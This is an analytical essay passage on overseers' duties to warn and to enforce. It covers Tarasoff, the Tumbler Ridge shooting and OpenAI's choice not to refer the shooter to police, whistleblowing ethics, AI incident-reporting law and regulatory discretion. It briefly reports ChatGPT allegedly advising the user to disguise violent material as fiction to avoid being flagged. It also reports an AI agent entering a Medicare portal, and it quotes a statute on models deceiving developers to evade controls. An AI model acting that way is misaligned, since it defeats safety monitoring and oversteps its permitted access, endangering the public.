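The duty to inquire also needs limits, because nobody can look into everything. Thompson's test sets a reasonable limit by requiring overseers to look into the kinds of failure that a competent person in their position would expect, and to look harder where the harm would be worse. Boeing's directors could have put aircraft safety on the agenda without reading every engineer's email.

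## Silence: when an overseer must warn others

Some overseers learn of a danger they have no power to remove. Suppose Varga inspects dams for the company that owns them. She finds muddy water seeping from the foot of an earth dam, a sign that a leak may be eroding the dam from the inside. Only the operations manager can open the gates and lower the reservoir. All Varga can do is warn someone, so if she keeps quiet and the dam fails, she will have to explain her silence.

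### Whom to tell

What can be done about Varga's warning depends on who hears it. Her superiors can lower the water that afternoon. If they won't, the state's dam regulator can order them to. The families in the valley can't operate the gates, but they can leave. Newspaper readers can do neither, though publicity may push the company or the regulator to act.

Varga's duty to tell her superiors is the easiest to establish, because reporting to them is part of her job and a mistaken report does little harm. If the muddy water turns out to be ordinary drainage, the manager has lost an hour. A false alarm in the valley could empty a town, and people might ignore the next warning. That is a good reason to report inside the company first when there is time. If the seepage is growing by the minute and the manager isn't answering his phone, she should ring the emergency services and the people in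 the valley.

Telling one person doesn't always end the duty to warn. If the manager files Varga's report and does nothing, the families are in as much danger as if she had never written it. She is less to blame than a colleague who saw the seepage and said nothing, but she now knows her report has protected nobody. A psychologist in California was in a similar position in 1969.

### *Tarasoff* and the identifiable victim

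Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. The officers found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then told the staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, who was abroad for the summer, or her parents. Poddar killed her that October, after she came home.

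In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court allowed Tatiana Tarasoff's parents to sue the therapists of Prosenjit Poddar, the patient who killed her. It held that a therapist who determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, or should determine this by professional standards, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The court had called this a duty to warn in a 1974 ruling, but the 1976 duty is broader, since reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. The majority held that confidentiality did not override this duty, writing that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". The duty rests on the therapist's special relationship with the patient, an exception to the usual rule that nobody has to control another person's conduct.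 The court rejected the claim that the police should have warned Tarasoff because they had no such relationship with her or Poddar.

Justice William Clark dissented. He thought therapists couldn't predict violence reliably, would confine too many patients to protect themselves, and would lose the trust of the people who most needed treatment. Some evidence supports him. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicides by about 5 per cent, perhaps because patients hid their intentions or therapists avoided dangerous patients. Homicide rates change for many reasons, so the evidence for that exact figure is weak, but it is enough to show that a duty to warn may not save lives overall.

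Courts and legislators have limited the duty, mostly by requiring an identifiable victim. In a 1980 case, Alameda County had released a boy who said he would kill some young child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The child's parents argued that the county should have warned the police, local families or the boy's mother, but the California Supreme Court held that it had no duty to warn them, because the boy had threatened a large group and no one in particular. California's legislature later protected therapists from liability unless a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states have different rules. For example, Washington's Supreme Court extended the duty in 2016 to anyone who was a foreseeable victim of the patient.

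The requirement that a victim be identifiable makes sense for warnings to victims. A therapist can't ring everyone in a neighbourhood, and families who heard that some child was in danger could do little but worry. The requirement makes less sense for reports to the police, who mainly need to know who the dangerous person is. An overseer who knows a man's name and address, and that he plans to shoot strangers somewhere, can give the police enough to act on even if she can't say whom he will shoot.

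Canada's Supreme Court took a wider view in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), in which a psychiatrist wanted to reveal an accused man's plan to attack sex workers in one district of Vancouver. The court allowed disclosure where there was a clear and imminent risk of serious injury or death to an identifiable person *or group*. The judges said that even a threat to kill someone in three years' time might count as imminent if it was convincing enough. They left open whether a professional must disclose such a danger, as opposed to being allowed to. But their reading of imminence fits later events elsewhere in British Columbia.

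### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, and the company banned it but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

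OpenAI admits everything here that concerns its own conduct. O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had to decide both whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. The reviewers were therefore overseers whose role included a duty to consider a warning. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*, the company would refer a user only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had found no credible or imminent planning.

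It is less certain what the reviewers themselves wanted. AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), a copy of a Wall Street Journal report, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen staff debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

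The victims' lawyers go further, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). They allege that the investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. Kwon said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. No court has yet decided who is right.

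After OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account, Van Rootselaar opened a second one. O'Leary writes that OpenAI discovered it only after the shooter's name became public, even though the company had a system for catching banned users who return. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a report by the magazine Mother Jones that she had used the first account to discuss an attack on a well-known shopping mall. According to the magazine, ChatGPT later advised her to present violent material as fiction so that OpenAI wouldn't flag her again.

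The police already knew Van Rootselaar. The Journal reported that they had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. This makes it hard to say what a call in June would have achieved. Given that history, officers might have taken the chats very seriously, or they might only have added a note to her file. British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", which is probably true but weaker than saying that it would have. As with Marsh and the lift cable, OpenAI's silence removed a chance of preventing the harm, and nobody knows how large that chance was.

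### Was the threshold reasonable?

If the account did fall short of OpenAI's threshold for referral, the company can say that it followed its own rule. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, thinks it should be judged by its processes and whether it followed them. He is right that the outcome alone proves little, since a decision not to refer an account will look wrong after a massacre even if it was reasonable at the time. But a company that sets its own threshold is responsible for that choice as well as for following it.

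The requirement that harm be imminent is the weakest part of the threshold. It suits a therapist, who will see the patient again next week and can wait to learn more before breaking a confidence. But OpenAI was about to ban the user and would learn nothing more about her unless its detection system caught her coming back, so this was its best opportunity to warn anyone. If she was dangerous but not yet ready to act, the company would stop watching her before she met the threshold for a warning.

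In her letter, O'Leary concedes part of this. She writes that OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She says that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She thereby admits that the old criteria missed a case the company now thinks it should report, but she doesn't admit negligence.

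OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria before its meeting with the ministers in February. O'Leary says that it had brought in outside experts "several months ago", but she doesn't say when the new criteria took effect. If they were in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to the accounts it had recently banned for violence. An overseer who decides that a test was too strict has a reason to recheck the cases it missed, as a laboratory does when it finds a fault in its equipment.

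In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter, writing that an apology was necessary "to recognize the harm and irreversible loss your community has suffered" (Fortune, 2026). Such an apology is a way of accepting answerability, but it doesn't settle liability, which the company is fighting in court.

### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued first, in March, alleging that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Seven families sued in California in April, and thirty people who had been at the school sued in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*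 (2026).

The province itself sued on 21 September, together with the local school district. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists claims for negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". The last claim raises the question of whether silence can amount to complicity. The province wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, among other things. It also disputes OpenAI's privacy argument. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* notes that OpenAI's privacy policy already let the company decide whether to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public, so OpenAI can't say that its promises to users prevented it from contacting them.

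OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits or send them to Canada, where the police officers, school officials and mental-health workers who might give evidence live. Its motion of 18 November covers 41 suits. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) summarises the arguments:

- neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, so the duty from *Tarasoff* doesn't apply;
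- the company had no other duty to tell the police;
- the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers conversations with a chatbot; and
- ChatGPT is a changing online service, so the law on defective products doesn't cover it.

OpenAI adds that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. In a separate suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it also denies that it had a duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

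The point about psychotherapists may well succeed in law, because a therapist has years of training and one patient in the room, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. It is weaker as a moral argument. Therapists have to consider warning others because they learn of threats in the course of their work and can judge how serious they are. OpenAI hired investigators to find threats and judge their seriousness. The investigators may have had less information than a therapist has, but that limits how confident they could be and doesn't remove their duty to consider a warning.

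She never mentioned the school, which matters more for a warning to the school than for a call to the RCMP. As far as anyone knows, the pupils weren't yet the target in June 2025, so nobody could have warned them then, but the RCMP needed only to know who she was.

In the main ruling so far, on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports her view that OpenAI hadn't shown specific, compelling reasons for sealing them. She called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental-health problems "a central issue in these cases" but didn't decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning. On 17 December she was due to hear the request to move the litigation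 to Canada.

### How many false reports a lower threshold produces

Reporting more users after a case like this would mostly mean reporting harmless people, even with an accurate test, because very few people who write violent things go on to attack anyone.

Suppose a chatbot company flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content. Twenty belong to people who will attack someone, and the rest belong to novelists, angry teenagers, players of violent games and people with frightening thoughts they will never act on. Under a strict threshold, the company reports 40 per cent of the future attackers and 0.1 per cent of the others. Under a lower threshold, it reports 80 per cent of the attackers and 2 per cent of the others.

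| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported | 8 | 16 |
| Harmless users reported | about 100 | about 2,000 |
| Share of reports that are right | about 7% | about 0.8% |

At the lower threshold, the company reports eight more future attackers and about 1,900 more harmless people, or nearly 240 for each extra attacker. If a police visit prevents one attack in four, the extra reports prevent two more attacks a year, with about 950 false reports for each attack prevented. If future attackers are ten times rarer, that number rises to about 9,500.

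Whether 950 false reports are too many depends on what happens to the people reported. If a trained officer knocks on the door, talks for twenty minutes and leaves, many people would accept that many false reports to prevent a school shooting. The same number is much harder to accept if officers arrive with guns drawn, if they take a teenager to a psychiatric ward, or if a record of the visit turns up years later when the person applies for a job. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the distress that unnecessary police involvement causes individuals and families, which is a legitimate reason for caution.

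Better review can help more than a lower threshold alone. If careful human reviewers still catch 16 of the 20 attackers but report only 0.5 per cent of the others, the number of harmless people reported falls from about 2,000 to 500. Compared with the strict threshold, the company then makes 50 extra false reports for each extra attacker it finds. Outside reviewers could have a similar effect. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, describes reported talks between the minister and Altman about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should hear about them.

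These figures are about policy and don't show that OpenAI was right about Van Rootselaar. People had read her account, and some reportedly thought she might act. If that is true, the chance that she was dangerous was much higher than the 1 in 5,000 that the example assigns to an average account among its 100,000 flags. A reviewer who relies on the base rate for all flagged users after reading something unusually alarming is ignoring the best evidence available.

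Real figures are scarce. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) relays the company's own count of more than 200 for three months, without a breakdown. Unless they know how many of those users were planning anything, or what the police did, outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is too low or still too high. OpenAI reports far more users for child abuse material, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. But those reports don't require the company to predict what a user will do, because possessing the material is already a crime.

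### Privacy

Geist worries mainly about everyone else who uses a chatbot. He argues that companies required to report what people type in private would watch users more closely, and that the same rule would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. People who feared a visit from the police might also stop describing violent thoughts to anyone, including a chatbot that could have steered them towards help, which is Clark's objection to *Tarasoff* on a larger scale.

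The objection is strongest against a duty to *look*. OpenAI was already scanning conversations in June 2025, and its staff had already read Van Rootselaar's. Calling the RCMP would then have intruded considerably on Van Rootselaar's privacy but very little on other users'. A law could require companies to report serious threats they find without making them search for more. Such a law would give companies a reason not to look, though, and extending it to threats they should have found would create the surveillance that Geist fears, so legislators can't fully avoid both problems.

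Overseers also cannot leave it to the police to ask for the information they need, because the police can only ask about an account if they know it exists. This remains a problem even though OpenAI will give governments data without the usual legal process if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2026).

Geist would begin by making companies publish their standards for referral and how many users they report each year. This would help, since ministers had to call OpenAI's executives to a meeting to learn what its policy was. In April the minister said that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was writing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). But a published threshold can still be a bad one, and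 describing it very precisely would help dangerous users stay just below it.

### When a reviewer loses the argument

Suppose Ferreira reviews flagged accounts for a chatbot company. She reads one user's messages, believes he is going to shoot people, and recommends calling the police. Her managers refuse, and the user is still free to act. Must she call the police herself?

The best-known answer to such questions comes from the philosopher Richard De George, who was writing about engineers whose companies sell dangerous products. He thinks an employee *may* go public if three conditions hold:

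1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm.
2. She has reported the threat to her immediate superior.
3. Her superior did nothing effective, and she has tried the other channels inside the company, including the board if necessary.

She *must* go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
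5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

Ferreira easily meets some of these conditions, since the harm is grave and she has told her managers. She may not have time to go up to the board, as the third condition requires, but that shouldn't stop her if the user says he will act tonight. The fourth condition, on evidence, is harder to meet because colleagues have read the same messages and disagree with her. But De George designed it for public announcements, which a company can't take back. A call to the police is private, and they can investigate before anyone suffers much harm, so it should require less evidence than a call to a newspaper, which would expose the user to millions of people and might also warn him.

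Her colleagues' disagreement still matters. Suppose twelve reviewers look at a harmless account, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of mistaking the user for a killer. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. If every reviewer reports whenever she is convinced, the company in effect adopts the threshold of its most alarmed employee. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the "unilateralist's curse". Reviewers who discuss a case aren't independent, so the real figure would probably be lower, but Ferreira should ask herself why the others weren't convinced.

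It also matters who overruled her and why. If experienced investigators weighed the same evidence and thought the man was fantasising, she has some reason to defer to them. She has no reason to defer to a publicist who overruled her because a police report would look bad, since that has nothing to do with whether the man is dangerous. The dispute over Lehane's role at OpenAI therefore matters even apart from the lawsuits. A reviewer who disagreed would have had a much stronger reason to warn someone outside the company on the plaintiffs' account than on Kwon's, in which she lost an argument about a hard case.

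In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis objects to De George's whole approach. De George treats the whistleblower as someone who rescues others from harm, but people aren't usually obliged to ruin themselves to rescue strangers. Whistleblowers often do ruin themselves, and they often prevent nothing. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* in January 1986, but his managers overruled him. Seven astronauts died. He later told a presidential commission what had happened, too late to save them. His colleagues shunned him, and his career at the company ended.

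Davis thinks the duty comes from the employee's own part in the wrong. He argues that she must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work and belongs to the organisation voluntarily. She must also believe, justifiably and correctly, that the organisation is doing serious wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. This explains why Boisjoly had something to put right even after the disaster. It also explains why the duty can require great sacrifice, since people may have to give up a lot to stop taking part in a wrong.

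The theory fits Ferreira's case badly. She did her work well and argued for the call, so it is hard to see what she contributed to the wrong. By Davis's test, a colleague whose careless review helped the managers say no has a stronger duty to speak than she does. That may be right about the colleague, but it would be strange if Ferreira's diligence released her from that duty.

Her duty is better based on her job, as Holt's was. Having agreed to look for threats and raise the alarm, she may have to accept consequences that a passer-by could refuse, such as an angry manager or a missed promotion. But the job doesn't oblige her to accept every consequence. If she would lose her home by speaking and the evidence is doubtful, she may stay silent without much blame, and more of the blame should go to those who made the consequences of speaking so severe.

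Companies can make it expensive to warn others. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't enforce such agreements. An employee like Ferreira also faces the more ordinary risk of being wrong. If she calls the police and the user turns out to be writing a novel, she has disclosed his private conversations against her employer's instructions without preventing any harm.

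### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law on reporting dangers from advanced AI. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers:

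- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or their theft or alteration, if this leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury; and
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

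A user who plans a shooting doesn't seem to fit any of these, so SB 53 probably would not have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar, even if it had been in force in June 2025.

The Act would probably not protect Ferreira either. It bars developers from punishing staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These rules would help a reviewer who found that a model could assist in making a biological weapon. But a single gunman falls below the threshold of 50 victims, and the Act doesn't protect staff who tell the local police or the press.

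The EU's AI Act has wider definitions. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the national authority. The provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties will matter mainly once the postponed rules on high-risk systems apply. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

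The EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive protects employees who report breaches of the Act. They may go to the authorities without first reporting inside the company. They may go to the public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the employees reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. De George is stricter and generally wants employees to exhaust internal channels first. But the directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, and a company that stays silent about a dangerous user may not have broken that law.

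Both laws mostly cover incidents that have already happened. They can help authorities prevent the next one, but neither imposes a general duty, like the one in *Tarasoff*, to act on a threat from a particular person before he carries it out.

Incident reports matter most when the victim doesn't know anything has happened. OpenAI delayed telling Australia that one of its AI agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Few of the reasons for silence about Van Rootselaar apply here. The company doesn't have to predict anyone's behaviour or expose a user's private thoughts, and a false alarm takes up some government staff time. A company may reasonably want a few days to work out what its agent did, but it can send a short notice first and the details later. Until the government is notified, it can't check its own records for damage, close the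 security gap or warn patients whose data may be at risk.

Data breach laws don't fill this gap well. Australia's scheme generally requires the organisation that holds the personal information to give notice of a breach. If an AI agent gets in without leaving obvious traces, that organisation may find out last, while the developer that can read the agent's logs may have no clear legal duty to tell it. SB 53 might not apply either, if nobody was injured and the agent didn't deceive its developer. The moral duty is clearer. A developer whose agent has entered someone else's system knows about a danger it helped create, so its silence leaves the victim worse off than a bystander's silence would.

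## Discretion and lax enforcement

Sometimes an overseer knows about a danger, has the power to remove it, and decides not to. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX once it had its analysts' estimate of further crashes, but it let the aircraft keep flying. Officials who make decisions like this usually say they were exercising discretion. This is often a good defense, since no regulator could punish every breach it finds, and few people would want one to try. But officials who failed to act out of indifference would also say they were exercising discretion.

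### What discretion is

Discretion is authority to choose among several permissible courses by one's own judgment. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared it to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only as a space that the surrounding rules leave open. In *The Model of Rules* (1967) he distinguished weak senses of the word from a strong one. Suppose a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has discretion in a weak sense, since he must judge who is most experienced, but the order sets the standard and he can get it wrong. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five men, he has discretion in the strong sense, because the order gives him no standard for choosing. (In Dworkin's other weak sense, an official has discretion if nobody can overrule her, like a referee whose decision is final.)

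Dworkin points out that the sergeant, even with strong discretion, can still be criticized for choosing stupidly, carelessly or out of spite. If he picks five men because they owe him money, he hasn't disobeyed the order, but they have a fair complaint.

Regulators often have less freedom than their statutes suggest. When an agency "may" suspend a licence under a statute, legislators have given it that power for a purpose, such as keeping passengers alive, and the agency can fail to serve that purpose. In *Padfield* (1968), a minister had refused to send milk producers' complaint about prices to an investigating committee, and the House of Lords held that he had to use his discretion to promote the aims of the Act that gave it to him. The word "may" means that an official isn't obliged to suspend a licence, but she still needs a reason for not suspending it.

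### Why overseers need it

A common reason for lax enforcement is a lack of staff. Suppose an agency has 5,000 sites to watch and ten inspectors who can each make 100 visits a year. It can visit every site once every five years, or it can visit only the 500 most dangerous sites, twice a year each. The second plan leaves 4,500 sites unchecked, but it may prevent more harm.

Rules are also imperfect. A care home may hold a fire door open with a magnet that releases when the alarm sounds, so that residents in wheelchairs can get through. Fining the home for breaking a rule about closed doors would make nobody safer. In *Getting Regulation Right*, Stanley and Wdowin (2018) compare regulation to refereeing, where "the secret is knowing when not to blow" the whistle, and warn that enforcement turns into box-ticking when regulators want to be seen doing something.

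A third reason is that punishment often works badly. Companies may treat fines as a cost of doing business, hide later breaches, or fight back. Williams (2018) adds in *Regulation Enables* that sanctions use up the regulator's resources and rarely make a company accept the rule behind them. Persuasion uses fewer resources and sometimes leads companies to accept the rule.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built a theory of enforcement around this point in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They arrange an agency's options as a pyramid, with most cases settled at the wide base. Suppose a ferry company's lifejackets have expired. The agency would work upwards through six levels:

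1. **Persuasion.** An inspector explains the problem, and a manager who simply hadn't noticed replaces the lifejackets.
2. **Warning letter.** If he doesn't, the agency tells him in writing what he must do, by when, and what will follow if he refuses.
3. **Civil penalty.** The company pays a fine, ideally one that costs more than new lifejackets.
4. **Criminal penalty.** Prosecutors charge the company, and perhaps its managers, who now risk a criminal record.
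5. **Licence suspension.** The ferries stay in port until the company complies.
6. **Licence revocation.** The company loses the right to run ferries.

The agency enforces more strictly when the company resists and more leniently when it cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that companies break rules for different reasons, and an inspector can't tell at first which reason applies. Treating every manager as a crook antagonises those who meant to comply, while trusting them all lets the calculating ones exploit her. It therefore makes sense to begin with trust and adjust enforcement to each company's response.

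The upper levels matter even if the agency seldom uses them, because a manager listens more carefully to advice from someone who can close his business. The middle levels matter too. If an agency can only give advice or revoke a licence, companies will know that it won't revoke one over lifejackets, and can ignore the advice.

Starting at the bottom of the pyramid is a mistake when the first failure could kill hundreds of people. If the ferry has a hole in its hull, the inspector should begin at level five. The theory also does not justify an agency's never going beyond persuasion. Such an agency can call itself responsive for years, because its conduct in any single case looks just like the first step of the pyramid.

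### Five marks of lax enforcement

Enforcement is lax when an overseer uses its enforcement powers far less than its duty requires. From outside, this can look the same as a reasoned decision not to act, so evidence of laxity has to come largely from how the overseer reached the decision.

Two hypothetical regulators, Lindqvist and Pryce, oversee fuel depots in neighbouring regions. At one depot in each region, the alarm that should sound when a petrol tank is nearly full has stopped working. Both regulators let the depots stay open. At each depot, a tank overflows, the vapour catches fire and a worker is badly burned.

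Lindqvist had written down that closing the depot at once would leave two hospitals short of fuel for their generators. She let it stay open on condition that someone watched the gauge during every delivery, and gave the owner three weeks to replace the alarm. When he missed the deadline, she fined him and set a date for closing the depot. The fire broke out two days before that date, after the man watching the gauge left his post. That spring, the ministry had refused her request for two more inspectors.

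Pryce's statute required him to test every alarm once a year, but he hadn't tested this one for three years. Tanker drivers had complained to him four times about spills, and he has no notes on what he made of the complaints. He had been discussing a job with the depot's owner. He had one inspector for 200 depots and had never asked for another.

A breached mandatory rule is the clearest sign of lax enforcement, because the overseer can't defend the breach as discretion. Pryce had no authority to skip the test, so there is no need to ask whether skipping it was wise. This sign is of little use against an agency whose statute imposes almost no firm duties. Relying on it can also be unfair, since one inspector may be unable to test 200 alarms.

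Without recorded reasons, people can easily mistake the absence of a decision for a decision. Lindqvist's note lets others check whether the hospitals needed the fuel. Pryce may have had reasons that he never wrote down, but he will struggle to show that he didn't invent them after the fire. Written reasons can also be worthless, as when an official stamps "low priority" on 400 files in an afternoon. The FAA's estimate made its decision on the MAX easier to examine but also harder to defend. The FAA could reply that the estimate covered the life of the fleet and that the agency expected new software within months, but the second crash came in about three months.

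Repeated inaction after warnings is stronger evidence of lax enforcement than a single lapse. Pryce might reasonably have thought the first complaint was exaggerated, but not the fourth. Lindqvist also received warnings, but responded to each with a tougher measure. A fair assessment has to consider how many complaints an agency receives, since an agency that receives 10,000 a year will almost always have set one aside before an accident.

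A conflict of interest takes away much of the reason for trusting a decision, even though it doesn't prove that the decision was bad. Outsiders defer to regulators partly because they think regulators have nothing to gain. Stanley and Wdowin list signs that an industry has captured its regulator, including announced inspections, frequent movement of staff between the two, and a reluctance to criticise each other. They mention Hector Sants, who ran Britain's financial regulator through the financial crisis and joined Barclays six months after leaving. Conflicts can also come from the job itself. Thompson observes that a legitimate goal such as increasing the energy supply can conflict with the duty to make drilling safe.

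Failure to ask for missing resources is the easiest mark for agencies to avoid. A regulator isn't responsible for missing inspections she had no staff to carry out, but she can usually write to ask for more staff. Because Lindqvist made a request, the ministry now has to explain why nobody visited some of her depots. Pryce made no request, so his ministry never had the chance to refuse one. Officials don't ask because it may annoy a minister who wants to hear that all is well, but that rarely excuses them.

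Lindqvist may still have made the wrong decision. Perhaps she should have closed the depot on the first day and found the hospitals another supplier. She is answerable for the worker's burns, and critics may find her explanation poor, but they would be accusing her of bad judgment, not lax enforcement.

The five marks are only evidence, so they can mislead. A regulator who keeps excellent files, has no ties to industry, and sincerely believes that companies can police themselves might show none of them and still do far less than her duty requires. She is harder to catch than Pryce and probably does more damage over a career.

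### What American courts protect

Judges are reluctant to second-guess an agency's choice of targets. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs in lethal injections because it had never approved them for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they can't review a decision not to enforce. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that an agency is better placed than judges to weigh whether anyone broke the law, whether it would win, and whether its staff have more important work. He added that an agency that declines to act generally doesn't use coercive power over anyone. However, its inaction can still harm the people it is supposed to protect.

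Congress can override the presumption by specifying when an agency must act. The Court also left open whether judges could intervene if an agency adopted a general policy so extreme that it abdicated its responsibilities.

The prisoners wanted a court to make an agency act, but people who have already been harmed usually want compensation. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets them sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it exempts "discretionary functions". The Court explained the limits of this exemption in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). At two months old, Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that its own regulations required.

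The Court asked whether the official had any choice and, if so, whether it was the kind of choice that involves considerations of public policy. If a regulation specifies exactly what an official must do, she has no discretion for the exemption to protect. A licence issued without the required data therefore fell outside the exemption, and the family could continue with their claim.

*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) widened the exemption where officials do have a choice. Thomas Gaubert was the largest shareholder in a Texas savings bank whose management federal regulators had replaced. The regulators then advised on its daily business, and it became insolvent. He sued for $100 million. The Court held that the exemption covers day-to-day decisions as well as high policy, and that the official's actual thinking doesn't matter as long as the choice is "susceptible to policy analysis". The exemption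 doesn't protect an official who crashes a car on the way to a meeting, because bad driving isn't a policy choice.

Under these rules, if Pryce were an American official, his government could face a claim for the alarm tests he skipped, provided the other requirements for negligence were met. It would probably not be liable for his ignoring the drivers' complaints, because choosing which complaints to pursue is open to policy analysis, even if he never did any. *Gaubert* thus protects discretion whether or not anyone exercised it. This is defensible in a suit for damages, since courts would otherwise spend months questioning officials about their motives, but it has little bearing on whether Pryce deserves blame.

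### Three Rivers and the Bank of England

For the worst cases, English law has a separate claim called misfeasance in public office, which is roughly the deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed in July 1991 after years of fraud, and more than 6,000 depositors sued the Bank of England, which had licensed and supervised it. They alleged misfeasance because they couldn't rely on negligence, as a statute protected the Bank of England from claims unless it had acted in bad faith.

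In *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England* (2000), the House of Lords explained that an official commits misfeasance in public office if he uses his power in order to injure someone, or if he acts knowing that he has no power to do so and that his act will probably injure the claimant. Recklessness is enough for the second form, but he must actually have suspected that he was acting unlawfully and that harm was likely, and gone ahead without caring. A failure to act also counts if he decided not to act, rather than forgot.

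In 2001 the Lords voted three to two to let the case go to trial. The trial opened in January 2004, took more than 250 days in court, and ended in November 2005 when BCCI's liquidators abandoned the claim. The judge later said the allegations of dishonesty had no foundation.

In 1992, an official inquiry under Lord Justice Bingham had already criticised the Bank's supervision of BCCI. The failure of the lawsuit doesn't contradict his criticism, because the depositors had to prove something much worse than weak supervision. By the same standard, Pryce would be liable if he suspected that skipping the tests was unlawful and likely to get someone burned, and skipped them anyway to please a future employer. He wouldn't be liable if he never thought about the tests.

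### Deepwater Horizon from the regulator's side

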